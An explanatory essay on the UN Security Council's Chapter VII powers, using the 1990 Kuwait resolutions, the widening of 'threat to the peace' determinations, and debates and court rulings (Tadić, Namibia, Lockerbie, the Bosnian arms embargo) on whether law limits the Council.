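# The UN Security Council's Chapter VII Powers as Emergency Authority over Global Threats

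## The Council's powers under Chapter VII

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter (Articles 39 to 51) covers threats to the peace, sanctions and the use of force. It allows the UN Security Council, a body of fifteen states, to find that international peace is threatened and then impose duties on all 193 UN members, cut a country off from trade, or permit military action against it. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

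The founding states signed the Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, with the failure of the League of Nations in mind. The League's council had no power to impose binding enforcement measures, as *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* (Wood and Sthoeger, 2022) points out. The Charter's signatories gave the new Council that power by treaty. In Article 24 they give it primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf, and in Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 brought most of these provisions into use within four months and remains the clearest example of how they fit together.

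### Kuwait, August to November 1990

Iraqi forces invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Kuwait and the United States wrote to the Council's president the same day, and the Council adopted resolution 660 by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not voting. Citing Articles 39 and 40 as its authority, the Council determined that the invasion was a breach of international peace and security and demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally to the positions its troops had held on 1 August.

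Before the Council can use the rest of Chapter VII, Article 39 requires it to find an act of aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to the peace. It can then recommend or decide on measures. Lawyers call this finding a threat determination. The Charter does not define any of the three terms. Under Article 40, the Council may "call upon" the parties to accept provisional measures before enforcement, such as a ceasefire or a withdrawal, that do not affect their legal claims. The wording leaves some doubt about whether such a call creates a legal duty, but Wood and Sthoeger think practice has settled that it does. The Council ordered a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 in 1948, and in the debate of 6 August 1990 France, China, Canada, Zaire and Ethiopia all treated the demand on Iraq as binding.

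Iraq did not withdraw from Kuwait. On 6 August, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 661* (1990) by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. It required all states to prevent imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, exports to them, and transfers of money to Iraq's government or to businesses in either territory. Medical supplies were exempt, as was food "in humanitarian circumstances". Measures that cut off nearly all of a country's trade and finance are called comprehensive sanctions. The Council's power to impose them comes from Article 41, which covers all measures short of armed force and lists examples, such as breaking off economic relations, transport links, communications and diplomatic ties. Wood and Sthoeger read that list as open-ended and find nothing in the Charter that requires Article 41 measures to be temporary. The Council set no end date for the embargo on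 Iraq, which outlasted the war and became controversial for the harm it did to civilians.

The sanctions on Iraq also harmed its trading partners. Under Article 50, a state that suffers special economic problems from sanctions on another country has the right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to compensation. By late December 1990, the committee overseeing the embargo had sent the Council recommendations on eighteen such states, including India, Poland, the Philippines and Yugoslavia.

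Between August and November the Council increased its pressure on Iraq in steps. On 9 August it declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void. On 25 August, in resolution 665, it authorised measures to halt ships and check their cargo, according to a British government table printed in Hansard (1990). On 29 November the UN Security Council's *Resolution 678* (1990) gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply with every demand in the Council's resolutions since August. If Iraq did not, states co-operating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to uphold those resolutions and restore peace and security in the area. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

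The resolution does not use the word "force", but an Associated Press summary in the Los Angeles Times noted that all the members agreed the phrase "all necessary means" would permit a military strike. The newspaper's own report of the vote, Los Angeles Times (1990), stressed that the resolution allowed military force without requiring it. The phrase has since become the usual formula for authorising force.

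The legal basis for such an authorisation can be unclear. Article 42 allows the Council to act by air, sea or land if it considers that measures under Article 41 would be inadequate or have proved so. In resolution 678 the Council made no express finding that the embargo had failed. It noted Iraq's refusal to comply and cited Chapter VII as a whole. Levin (2024) observes in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* that the Council rarely names a specific article when it authorises force. Levin also reports a minority view among scholars that coalitions of this kind rely on Article 51, the right of self-defence.

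Article 51 preserves the right of a state under armed attack, and of states that come to its aid, to fight back without a Council vote until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. States must immediately report to the Council what they do in self-defence. The Council affirmed this right in the resolution that imposed the embargo, which suggests that its members did not think sanctions alone ended the right. Kuwait's allies therefore had an arguable case for fighting even without resolution 678. The resolution gave them a firmer case and a wider purpose, since restoring peace and security "in the area" can go beyond expelling an invader.

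### Nine votes and no veto

Under Article 27, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any permanent member can therefore veto a draft by voting against it. The threshold rose from seven votes to nine in 1965, when an amendment enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen. It gives the elected members some power too, because a draft fails if seven of the ten withhold their votes, even if all five permanent members support it.

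Read literally, Article 27 would seem to require a yes vote from each permanent member, in which case China's abstention would have defeated resolution 678. South Africa made the same argument about Article 27 before the International Court of Justice when it contested the Council's request for a legal opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, because two permanent members had abstained on the request. The Court rejected the argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971). It found that over many years the Council's presidents and members, especially the permanent ones, had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption, and that the UN's members had generally accepted this. To block a resolution, a permanent member must vote against it. The Court based this conclusion on practice and made little attempt to derive it from the wording of Article 27.

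Much of the Council's business now depends on permanent members abstaining on resolutions they are unwilling to support, instead of vetoing them. At least four of the five did so in 2025. China and Russia abstained on two resolutions that authorised armed missions, one in Haiti and one in Gaza, according to the *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. France and the United Kingdom abstained on a resolution urging an end to the war in Ukraine.

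Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and under Article 52(3), on settling local disputes through regional bodies. A permanent member may therefore vote on its own conduct under Chapter VII, which is the basis for much of the criticism of the veto.

### Which decisions bind, and why they override treaties

Article 25 requires UN members to carry out the Council's binding decisions, but they are free not to follow its recommendations. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice held that binding decisions apply even to states that voted against them or were not on the Council, because the Council would otherwise lose its essential functions. The Court also held that the Council can bind members outside Chapter VII. Whether it has done so depends on the resolution's wording, the preceding debate,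 the Charter provisions invoked and the surrounding circumstances.

The wording of the Kuwait resolutions ranges from binding orders to permissions and requests. In resolution 661 the Council "decides" that all states "shall prevent" trade with Iraq, which obliged UN members to enforce the embargo, including Cuba and Yemen, which had not voted for it. The Council "calls upon" states outside the UN to comply because the Charter cannot bind non-members. In resolution 678 it "authorizes" force, without requiring any state to send troops, and "requests" all states to support the operation.

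Under Article 103, a UN member's obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. This rule extends to the Council's decisions because members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry them out. A member with a treaty promising to keep trade open with Iraq, for example, would still have had to stop the trade that Resolution 661 prohibited. Without this rule, a target country could protect itself from an embargo by signing trade treaties in advance. Article 103 covers agreements under international law, so the Council dealt with commercial arrangements separately, calling on states to apply the embargo regardless of existing contracts and licences.

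Wood and Sthoeger's *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* (2022) calls Article 103 the chief "constitutional" element of the Charter but rejects the idea that the Charter is a constitution for the world. How far courts can hold the Council to legal limits is disputed.

### Force by permission

The Charter's drafters intended the Council to have troops on call. Under Article 43, all members undertake to make forces, assistance and facilities available to it, on terms set by special agreements that the Council would negotiate "as soon as possible". Article 45 adds national air contingents for urgent action. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would provide strategic direction.

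The Council has never concluded one of these agreements. According to Levin, it gave the Military Staff Committee the task in 1946, and in April 1947 the Committee reported agreement on 25 of 41 draft articles. Its members disagreed over who should supply what. The Soviet Union wanted equal contributions, fearing that any other arrangement would favour its Western rivals. The other four wanted comparable contributions, so that each country could offer what it had. Some historians put more weight on a general reluctance to surrender control of national armies. That explanation gains some support from the period after the Cold War, when Russia spoke in favour of Article 43 agreements and the United States and the United Kingdom were reluctant. During the Gulf War, the United States opposed placing allied forces under the Committee.

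The Council authorises willing states to fight, and those states choose whether to take part, what forces to send and who commands them. Article 48 provides part of the legal basis, since it lets the Council have some members, rather than all, carry out its decisions. Levin, counting narrowly, finds three operations in which coalitions enforced the Council's decisions by force: Korea, Kuwait and Libya. This arrangement let the Council act without a standing army, which its members could not agree on. It also means that an authorisation has effect only if a capable state is willing to act on it, and that the Council has little control over the operation afterwards. In resolution 678, the Council asked the coalition only to keep it "regularly informed".

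### From rare use to regular use

Wood and Sthoeger note that the Council seldom imposed measures under Article 41 during the Cold War but has since done so regularly, in response to many kinds of situation. The numbering of its resolutions gives a rough sense of the change. The Council took more than 44 years to reach resolution 660, but by January 2022 it had passed 2,600. That is about 15 a year before the invasion of Kuwait and about 60 a year after it. These figures include resolutions unrelated to Chapter VII, so they measure the Council's general activity and only indirectly its use of coercion.

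Security Council Report counts 44 resolutions in 2025, down from 57 in 2021 and the fewest since 1991. Of these, 61.4 percent were unanimous, compared with 83.9 percent from 2014 to 2023. Yet the Council still responds to some attacks much as it did in August 1990. In resolution 2817, adopted on 11 March 2026, it condemned Iranian strikes on the Gulf states and Jordan, determined that they were a serious threat to international peace and security, and demanded that Iran stop them, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*.

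### Chapter VII as an emergency power

An emergency power is authority to set aside the ordinary limits on governing because of an exceptional danger. In international law, a state ordinarily takes on new treaty duties only by consent, must keep the treaties it has made, and may use force only in self-defence. Chapter VII allows the Council to set aside each of these limits. Any emergency power can be described by what triggers it, who decides, what measures it allows and how it ends.

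| Feature | Under Chapter VII | Kuwait, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threat determination (Article 39) | The finding in resolution 660 that the invasion breached the peace |
| Decider | The Council, by nine votes and no veto | Majorities of 14, 13 and 12 |
| Measures | Provisional measures, sanctions, force (Articles 40 to 42) | Demand to withdraw, embargo, "all necessary means" |
| End | No term in the Charter; the Council decides | No end date in resolution 661 or 678 |

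The Charter does not define the terms in Article 39 that trigger Chapter VII, and the Council does not always say openly that they apply. When it ordered Iran to suspend nuclear work in 2006, it expressed concern about "proliferation risks" without making an explicit finding under Article 39. Wood and Sthoeger accept that the finding may have been implicit, but maintain that the Council should make one before using any part of Chapter VII.

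The same body declares the emergency, chooses the response and decides when the danger has passed. This matters most when a measure should end, because lifting one that has no time limit takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. One permanent member can therefore keep a measure in force when the other fourteen members want to drop it. The Council can avoid this by setting a time limit, as it did in 2025 when it authorised the force in Haiti for an initial twelve months.

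There are four main competing views of this power. Defenders of wide discretion hold that the Council must be free to identify threats and choose its response, because nobody can list every danger in advance. Many lawyers respond that the Charter and the most basic rules of international law limit the Council, and that courts may review whether it has respected those limits. Critics of open-ended measures argue that powers meant for emergencies have become a permanent form of rule. Opponents of the veto and the Council's current membership object mainly to who decides, because five states can shield themselves and their allies from rules they impose on everyone else.

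## The case for wide discretion to name and meet threats

Defenders of wide discretion think it made sense to leave "threat to the peace" undefined. They argue that a closed list of dangers would soon have gone out of date, and that a Council that had to satisfy a fixed test would act late or not at all. The records of the 1945 conference support most of this argument, but give much less support to the further claim that no law limits the Council.

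### What the drafters chose

At San Francisco, a committee revised the enforcement provisions that the great powers had drafted at Dumbarton Oaks the year before. Its rapporteur, the French statesman Joseph Paul-Boncour, summarized the debates on 10 June 1945 in a report printed in United Nations Information Organizations' *Documents of the United Nations Conference on International Organization* (1945). Some delegations wanted to list acts of aggression that would trigger action automatically, while leaving the Council free to add others. The idea had considerable support, but the majority thought military technology was changing too fast for a complete list. They also feared that an aggressor could exploit the omissions, that the Council might take unlisted acts less seriously, and that automatic action in the listed cases could come too early. The committee left to the Council "the entire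 decision" on what counts as a threat, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

The committee also protected the Council's choice of response. A drafting subcommittee had proposed that the Council could decide whether to enforce against a threat but would have to do so after a breach or aggression. The full committee feared this would limit the Council's "free discretion" and approved a looser text, based on a Chinese motion, by 35 votes to 1. Norway proposed an amendment mentioning that the Council could take over the administration of a territory when its ruler's continued control threatened the peace. It withdrew the amendment after hearing that a reference to one procedure might seem to exclude others. In 1999 the Council took over the administration of Kosovo and East Timor, although the Charter never mentions such a power, which is good evidence that the drafters were right to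 be cautious about listing measures.

This freedom came with a condition. Paul-Boncour had told the committee at the outset that the Council would choose when and how to intervene, with the "sole reserve" that it act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. (*Decision on the Defence Motion on Jurisdiction* (1995), from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), quotes the passage.) When some delegations asked to spell out that condition in the enforcement provisions, the committee declined because the draft already contained it elsewhere. The drafters therefore wanted the Council to be very free, but they still described it as subject to some law.

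### How far the discretion goes

In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Oosthuizen (1999) defends the extreme position that international law sets no limits on the Council's enforcement powers. The argument rests on a reading of the Charter and a rejection of jus cogens, the rules of international law that allow no departure, such as the ban on genocide. The rejection is essential because such rules, if they exist and bind the Council, would limit its powers. The article opens with a passage from *Leviathan* in which Hobbes argues that whoever has the right to an end, here peace and defence, also has the right to the means, and so must be the judge of what serves peace and what hinders it.

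Hobbes makes a fair case that somebody must have the last word, but it does not follow that no rule applies to that person. A referee's decision can be final and still be wrong under the rules. Oosthuizen's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the caveat Paul-Boncour stated in 1945.

Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The UN Security Council and International Law*, take a more moderate view and object to commentators who treat the Council as a purely political body that can do anything. They think it has wide discretion both in finding a threat and in choosing measures, but is "not unbound by law". The Charter binds the Council, and many lawyers would say jus cogens does too. Wood and Sthoeger argue that the looseness of these limits has allowed the Council to adapt, and that without it the Council could not have set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda or authorised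 force to end mass atrocities.

In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. Wood and Sthoeger find it hard to imagine a case in which one could reasonably say that the Council had exceeded its powers, particularly in identifying a threat. They rely on political restraint, since the Council depends entirely on states to carry out its decisions and states can be slow to comply. Wood spent more than three decades as a legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, including three years at the UK mission to the UN, so he knows the Council's practice firsthand, but he learned it while working for a permanent member.

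### From Franco's Spain to Haiti

In 1946 the Council worked with a much narrower idea of a threat. Poland wanted action against General Franco's government in Spain, which had been close to the defeated Axis powers. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 4* (1946) set up a sub-committee of five to find out whether the situation endangered international peace. The sub-committee found that Franco's activities did "not at present constitute an existing threat to the peace", so the Council had "no jurisdiction" to order enforcement, as quoted in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*. It called the regime a potential menace, which left the Council only its powers of peaceful settlement. It also suggested passing the question to the General Assembly, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Report on Franco Regime*. Council members could not agree on that step, and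 the Council's *Resolution 7* (1946) only kept Spain under "continuous observation".

The sub-committee treated Article 39 as a real threshold that depended on facts, and that a distasteful government might not meet. The British government had advised it that the Spanish army could not mount an effective attack. The Spectator (1946) objected even to the weaker label, "a potential menace", pointing out that it could describe any regime with forces strong enough to injure a neighbour.

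Twenty years later the Council lowered the threshold for finding a threat. The white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, had declared independence in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. In April 1966 the Council found that oil shipments bound for Rhodesia through the port of Beira in Mozambique threatened the peace, and called upon Britain to stop the tankers, by force if necessary. In December, in resolution 232, it found that the situation in Rhodesia itself was a threat and imposed its first binding sanctions. Rhodesia had not invaded anyone, but the Council now accepted that a denial of self-government inside one territory could count as an international threat, partly because of how neighbouring states might react.

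South Africa was a harder case because it was a sovereign UN member. In resolution 418 of November 1977, the Council imposed a binding arms embargo on it, the first mandatory sanctions against a member state. The Council found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was the threat to the peace, having regard to the government's "policies and acts", which included attacks on neighbouring states as well as repression at home. Later accounts often say that the Council declared apartheid itself a threat, but the resolution took account of internal repression without making it a sufficient ground.

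The Council dropped most of that caution in Somalia. The state had collapsed into civil war and famine, and armed groups were looting food aid. In resolution 794 of December 1992, members unanimously found that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" was itself a threat to international peace, and authorised a US-led force to protect relief. They did not base the finding on a cross-border attack or on a government's conduct, as Somalia had no functioning government. To reassure states worried about the precedent, they described the situation as unique.

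They used the same word about Haiti in July 1994, when resolution 940 permitted "all necessary means" to remove the military rulers who had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, and to return him to office. Brazil and China abstained. The crisis affected other countries because refugees were leaving Haiti by boat, but the authorised aim was a change of government. The Council had not previously approved force to restore an elected leader.

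Lawyers have used the Council's actions as precedents even when the Council declared a case unique. When the ICTY judges explained in 1995 why the Council could create a criminal court, they cited its action on Rhodesia, South Africa, Somalia and Haiti and found that only the means were new. Extending the power by precedent lets the Council respond to events nobody foresaw, as defenders of wide discretion want. It also leaves the power without an obvious limit, and the Council has never adopted a general test that would set one.

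### Ebola, COVID-19 and climate change

In resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no person or group had caused the outbreak. Sergeev and Lee, in *From State Security to Human Security*, see the resolution as part of a gradual move from protecting states against invasion to protecting people against a wider set of dangers. They also credit it with providing the basis for the UN's first public health mission.

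The Council described COVID-19 differently in resolution 2532, adopted on 1 July 2020, where it considered the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) cites both phrases as evidence that a threat need not involve violence. But the second phrase comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, the same category that the sub-committee on Spain fell back on in 1946.

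| | Ebola, resolution 2177 (2014) | COVID-19, resolution 2532 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "a threat" to peace and security | "likely to endanger" peace and security |
| Matching part of the Charter | Article 39, in Chapter VII | Articles 33 and 34, in Chapter VI |
| Powers the finding opens | Recommendations, sanctions, force | Investigation and recommendations for peaceful settlement |
| What the Council did | Called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions; imposed no sanctions | Demanded a general ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda and a 90-day humanitarian pause |

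*The Security Council*, a chapter of the United Nations' yearbook for 1946–47, describes the same division of powers. After the Ebola finding, the Council could have ordered states to reopen their borders, but it chose not to. After the COVID-19 resolution, it would have needed a new finding before giving such an order. The warring parties may still have had a legal duty to obey the ceasefire demand, because the Council can sometimes bind members outside Chapter VII.

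Severity does not explain the difference. Ebola had killed fewer than 3,000 people when the Council called it a threat, while COVID-19 had killed about half a million when the Council adopted resolution 2532. A defender of the Council could answer that Ebola was directly linked to peace because it was undoing years of recovery from civil war in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The distinction is reasonable, although COVID-19 also hit countries at war.

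The Council's widening view of what counts as a threat stopped at climate change. On 13 December 2021 it voted on a draft by Ireland and Niger that asked the UN Secretary-General to include climate-related security risks in the UN's conflict-prevention work. Twelve members voted in favour, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft. Russia objected that it would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one, and India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where all states take part.

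The draft contained no sanctions and no finding under Article 39, so its opponents were resisting a first step well short of Chapter VII. The Council has dealt with climate-related risks in other contexts, as Security Council Report notes, but it has no general resolution on them. The vote is evidence against Sergeev and Lee's expectation that human security will gradually replace the older idea of security. It is also consistent with their observation that the Council's wider role works best where the powers' interests do not conflict.

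### Is a threat whatever the Council votes it is?

If the Council can choose whether to call almost anything a threat, Article 39 may not be a legal standard at all. Al-Jbori (2026) makes this objection in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, writing that Article 39 works "less as a legal standard than as a voting outcome". In the recent war with Iran, for example, the Council condemned Iran's strikes as a threat in resolution 2817 but made no finding about the strikes that had opened the wider war in February. The United States, which has a veto, was a party to that war.

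The Council found in resolution 2165 of July 2014 that Syria's worsening humanitarian situation threatened peace in the region, so Al-Jbori goes too far in claiming that it never agreed the war there met the threshold. Its members could agree on that finding though they remained divided over what to do about the war.

Defenders can accept much of the objection and reply that the vote is the safeguard. A finding needs the support of at least four elected members, and any of the five permanent members, which are often rivals, can veto it. A threat that only one government imagines is unlikely to pass, and Council members can judge a new danger better than drafters could have defined it decades earlier. Delegates made a version of this argument in 1945. According to the United Nations Information Organizations records, those who opposed giving the General Assembly a share in enforcement decisions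 said that the Council deserved "full confidence" because the Assembly elected most of its members.

There is also some evidence that the votes are not arbitrary. Paige (2019) studied how the permanent members justified their positions in Council meetings and concluded that each has a consistent understanding of what counts as a threat to the peace. This makes the Council's findings more predictable than critics suggest. But the five members still interpret the Charter's phrase by their own national standards, and the Council's findings depend on where those standards overlap.

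The reply works much better against false alarms than against silence, because a high threshold that makes it difficult to declare a nonexistent threat also makes it easy to block a finding about a real one. The delegates of 1945 partly acknowledged this when they said that the Council would express the Assembly's opinions but set aside "the question of the unanimity of the permanent members." Despite his criticism, Al-Jbori would keep Article 39 flexible, because states could evade a rigid threshold just as easily and it would be less suited to new dangers. He wants the Council to apply stated criteria so that a refusal to name a threat becomes harder to defend.

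Some lawyers think the Charter already forbids such refusals. Article 39 provides that the Council "shall determine" the existence of a threat. Đipalo, in *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace*, reads this as a duty and argues that the Council breached it by making no such finding about Iraq in 2014. The drafting record only partly supports that reading. The committee at San Francisco agreed unanimously that flagrant aggression endangering a member's existence should meet with enforcement "without delay". It recorded this view in its report but left the Council free under the Charter to decide otherwise.

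## The case that law limits the Council

If the Council has a duty to name real threats, it is subject to law, and on the constitutional view law also limits its powers. States created the Council by treaty and gave it particular powers for particular purposes, so it has no authority beyond what the treaty grants. The American lawyer Thomas Franck compares the Charter to the US Constitution, because a document that delegates a list of powers also limits them by implication. Orakhelashvili (2007) takes a stricter view in *The Acts of the Security Council*, arguing that the Council's task of keeping the peace comes from specific legal rules, not from some higher value of peace, so it may keep the peace only in the ways those rules allow.

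Even judges reluctant to interfere with the Council have accepted that law limits its powers. Sir Robert Jennings, a former president of the International Court of Justice, sat as Britain's chosen judge in the 1998 stage of Libya's case over the Lockerbie bombing and dissented in Britain's favour. He still wrote, in a passage Orakhelashvili quotes, that discretionary powers are "derived from the law, and are therefore governed and qualified by the law". It is harder to establish what the limits are and who can apply them.

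### The Tadić appeal

The fullest judicial answer came from the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council itself had created as a Chapter VII measure in resolution 827 of May 1993. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb defendant, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. The trial judges held in August 1995 that they had no authority to rule on the point. The appeals judges ruled on it two months later, in the *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995).

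The appeals judges first considered whether they could review the Council's decision at all. The trial judges had said that a criminal tribunal is not a constitutional court set up to review UN bodies. The appeals judges agreed but thought this did not settle the matter, because every court has to establish whether it has jurisdiction, and a court that was not validly created has none. They therefore claimed only an "incidental" power to examine the Council's decision as far as necessary to decide whether they could try Tadić. They conceded that a court can review less when the Council has wider discretion, but thought that some power of review survives, particularly where a decision plainly contradicts the Charter's Purposes and Principles (Articles 1 and 2). They also rejected the prosecutor's argument that the question was too political for judges, because answering it required interpreting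 a treaty.

The judges next considered whether the Council has any legal limits. The Council belongs to an organisation founded by treaty, so it cannot have powers that the organisation lacks, or take over powers that the treaty gives to another UN body. Article 24(2) also requires it to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles. The judges concluded that neither the text nor the spirit of the Charter leaves the Council "unbound by law".

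The same limit applies to a threat determination. The judges thought that aggression lends itself to a legal test, whereas a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept", but that the Council's finding must still stay, at the very least, within the Charter's Purposes and Principles. They did not say what a finding outside those limits would look like, and did not need to, because Tadić had stopped contesting the finding and a war was under way. An international war would be a breach of the peace, and the Council had long treated civil wars as threats to the peace, including those in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia, with the acceptance of the UN's members.

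The remaining question was whether the Council could create a tribunal. Tadić pointed out that Articles 41 and 42 do not mention courts. The judges ruled out Article 42, which concerns military action, and Article 40, which allows only provisional measures, as the legal basis. But they read the sanctions listed in Article 41 as examples, so that the article requires only that a measure not involve force. They also found that it does not limit the Council to measures that states carry out, reasoning that if the UN can act through its members, it can certainly act directly when it has the means.

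Tadić also argued that the Council, which has no judicial powers, could not give any to a court. The judges replied that the Council was using a court as a tool for keeping the peace, not delegating its own functions, much as the General Assembly had set up a peacekeeping force in the Middle East in 1956 without having military powers of its own. Tadić's other objection was that the tribunal had done nothing for peace in Yugoslavia, where the war was still going on. The judges answered that a measure's legality does not depend on whether it works and that Article 39 leaves the choice of means to the Council, and they found the tribunal lawful.

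A ruling for Tadić would have abolished the court that made it, which is a reason to discount the result. It is less of a reason to discount what the judges said about limits on the Council, since they could have avoided the subject by agreeing with the trial judges. Orakhelashvili overstates the decision when he writes that the tribunal passed its own judgment on whether a threat existed. The tribunal gave reasons for thinking that one did, but Tadić had already conceded the point.

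### Four proposed limits

Article 24(2), which requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, is the limit with the clearest basis in the Charter. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice quoted a 1947 statement by the Secretary-General that the Council is limited only by the principles and purposes in the Charter's first chapter. The Court used the statement to support general powers beyond those the Charter lists. The ICTY thought that enforcement measures have to fit within Articles 41 and 42. The difference matters little in practice because Article 41 is so open-ended.

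A bigger difficulty is that the Purposes and Principles rule out little. Article 1(1) requires the UN to follow "justice and international law" when it settles disputes peacefully, but does not extend that requirement to collective measures against threats. Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of domestic affairs, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. The remaining limits, chiefly self-determination and respect for human rights, would let a court condemn little more than extreme decisions.

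The argument from jus cogens is that states cannot make a valid treaty that conflicts with a jus cogens rule, so they cannot use a treaty to give an institution the power to break one. Article 103 does not help the Council, because it ranks Charter obligations above only those in other agreements. Anyone who accepts that jus cogens exists will find this hard to answer, and most of the disagreement is about which rules qualify. In the 1960s the UN's International Law Commission gave aggression, genocide and slavery as examples, along with basic human rights and self-determination. Orakhelashvili would include fair trial, personal liberty and freedom of expression. His test is whether two states could validly agree by treaty to set the right aside, and he thinks a right can pass even if it allows exceptions, as long as its core is fixed. Courts could examine a good deal of ordinary sanctions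 practice on his reading, but would almost never have occasion to on a narrow one.

Human rights can also limit the Council in their own right, on the basis of Articles 1(3) and 55. Orakhelashvili points out that the International Court of Justice found Iran's detention of American embassy staff incompatible with the Charter's principles, and he argues that the UN cannot hold its members to principles it is free to ignore. But on a plain reading of Article 103, a binding Council decision prevails over a human rights convention, because the convention is an international agreement. The English Court of Appeal took that view in 2006 and refused to put human rights treaties in a special category. Orakhelashvili replies that these treaties create duties to the whole community of states and are more than bargains between governments. That may well be true, but Article 103 contains no exception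 for such treaties.

Proportionality, the idea that a measure should do no more harm than its purpose justifies, has the weakest basis. Article 42 permits such military action "as may be necessary", which implies some restraint. Orakhelashvili argues that the Council should not use Chapter VII where it can deal with a situation by other means. The ICTY accepted that the Council's judgment of what is suitable is "not unfettered", but declined to second-guess it. No international court has held a Council measure void because it was excessive.

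### The Bosnian arms embargo

In September 1991 the Council banned all arms deliveries to Yugoslavia, in resolution 713, at Yugoslavia's request. The embargo still applied to Bosnia after it became independent the following spring. In 1993 Bosnia sued what was left of Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention and asked the International Court of Justice to declare that Bosnia must have the means to prevent genocide, an indirect challenge to the embargo. The Court made its order without dealing with that question, but Elihu Lauterpacht addressed it in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht*. Bosnia had appointed him to the bench for the case, as a party may when no judge has its nationality.

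Lauterpacht first rejected Bosnia's easier arguments. The embargo was valid on its face, and the Council plainly meant it to cover the new state, since it had debated an exemption in June 1993 and not adopted it, with six members voting in favor and nine abstaining. He also thought the Court could not substitute its own view for the Council's on whether a threat existed or what political steps to take.

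Lauterpacht noted that the embargo left Bosnia's Muslims less able to resist ethnic cleansing. Bosnian Serbs could draw on the Yugoslav army's stocks, Serbian arms factories and weapons smuggled up the Danube, while the Muslims had nothing comparable. He thought the Council had in effect called on UN members to support genocide to some degree, "albeit unknowingly and assuredly unwillingly". Article 103 could not make this lawful, because the ban on genocide is jus cogens. He wrote that, in strict logic, the embargo may have stopped binding states with regard to Bosnia, leaving them free to ignore it but not obliged to send weapons.

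He did not insist on that conclusion. Several steps in the argument were debatable, including whether the embargo had caused the imbalance in arms, whether the imbalance had contributed to genocide, and whether a resolution that comes to violate jus cogens automatically becomes void. He preferred that the Court take the milder course of telling the Council that the embargo's validity had become doubtful and leaving the Council to reconsider.

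His caution was sensible, because when the Court decided the case in 2007, it found genocide proved only at Srebrenica in July 1995, almost two years after he wrote. But he was generous to the Council in writing "unknowingly", because the General Assembly had already linked the imbalance in weapons to ethnic cleansing in December 1992. Jus cogens would clearly invalidate an order to commit genocide, but the Council is never going to give one. A real case is more likely to involve a measure that is lawful in itself and does its harm through other people's crimes, and jus cogens is much harder to apply to such a measure. The Council kept the embargo until the peace settlement at the end of 1995.

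### Review by the International Court

Nobody can sue the Security Council. Only states can be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice, and an advisory opinion requires a request from the General Assembly, the Council or another authorised UN body. The legality of a resolution therefore comes up only when a court is deciding some other question.

The General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate to govern Namibia in 1966, and the Security Council later declared South Africa's presence there illegal. Before the International Court of Justice, France and South Africa objected that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The Court said that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over UN bodies, but that it would consider the objections before stating what the resolutions required. It tested the Assembly's decision against the ordinary law on ending a treaty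 after a serious breach, and found that the Council had acted in conformity with the Charter's purposes and principles. The Court's disclaimer rules out a free-standing power to annul resolutions, but the rest of the opinion is hard to describe as anything other than review.

Libya's case put the Court under more pressure. A bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988, killing 270 people, and Britain and the United States demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya relied on the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against civil aviation, which lets a state prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them. It sued both countries on 3 March 1992 and asked the Court to forbid any attempt to coerce it while the case was pending. Three days after the hearings on that request ended, the Council adopted resolution 748. The Council found that Libya's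 failure to comply with its earlier requests was a threat to the peace, ordered Libya to comply, and imposed sanctions from 15 April.

In *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request on 14 April by eleven votes to five. It held that both countries had a duty to carry out the Council's decisions, that this duty "prima facie" extended to resolution 748, and that under Article 103 it prevailed over the Montreal Convention. Libya had argued that the Council used Chapter VII as a pretext for avoiding the Convention. The Court did not answer that charge, and said it was not definitively determining the resolution's legal effect. It thus presumed the resolution valid and left Libya free to argue otherwise later.

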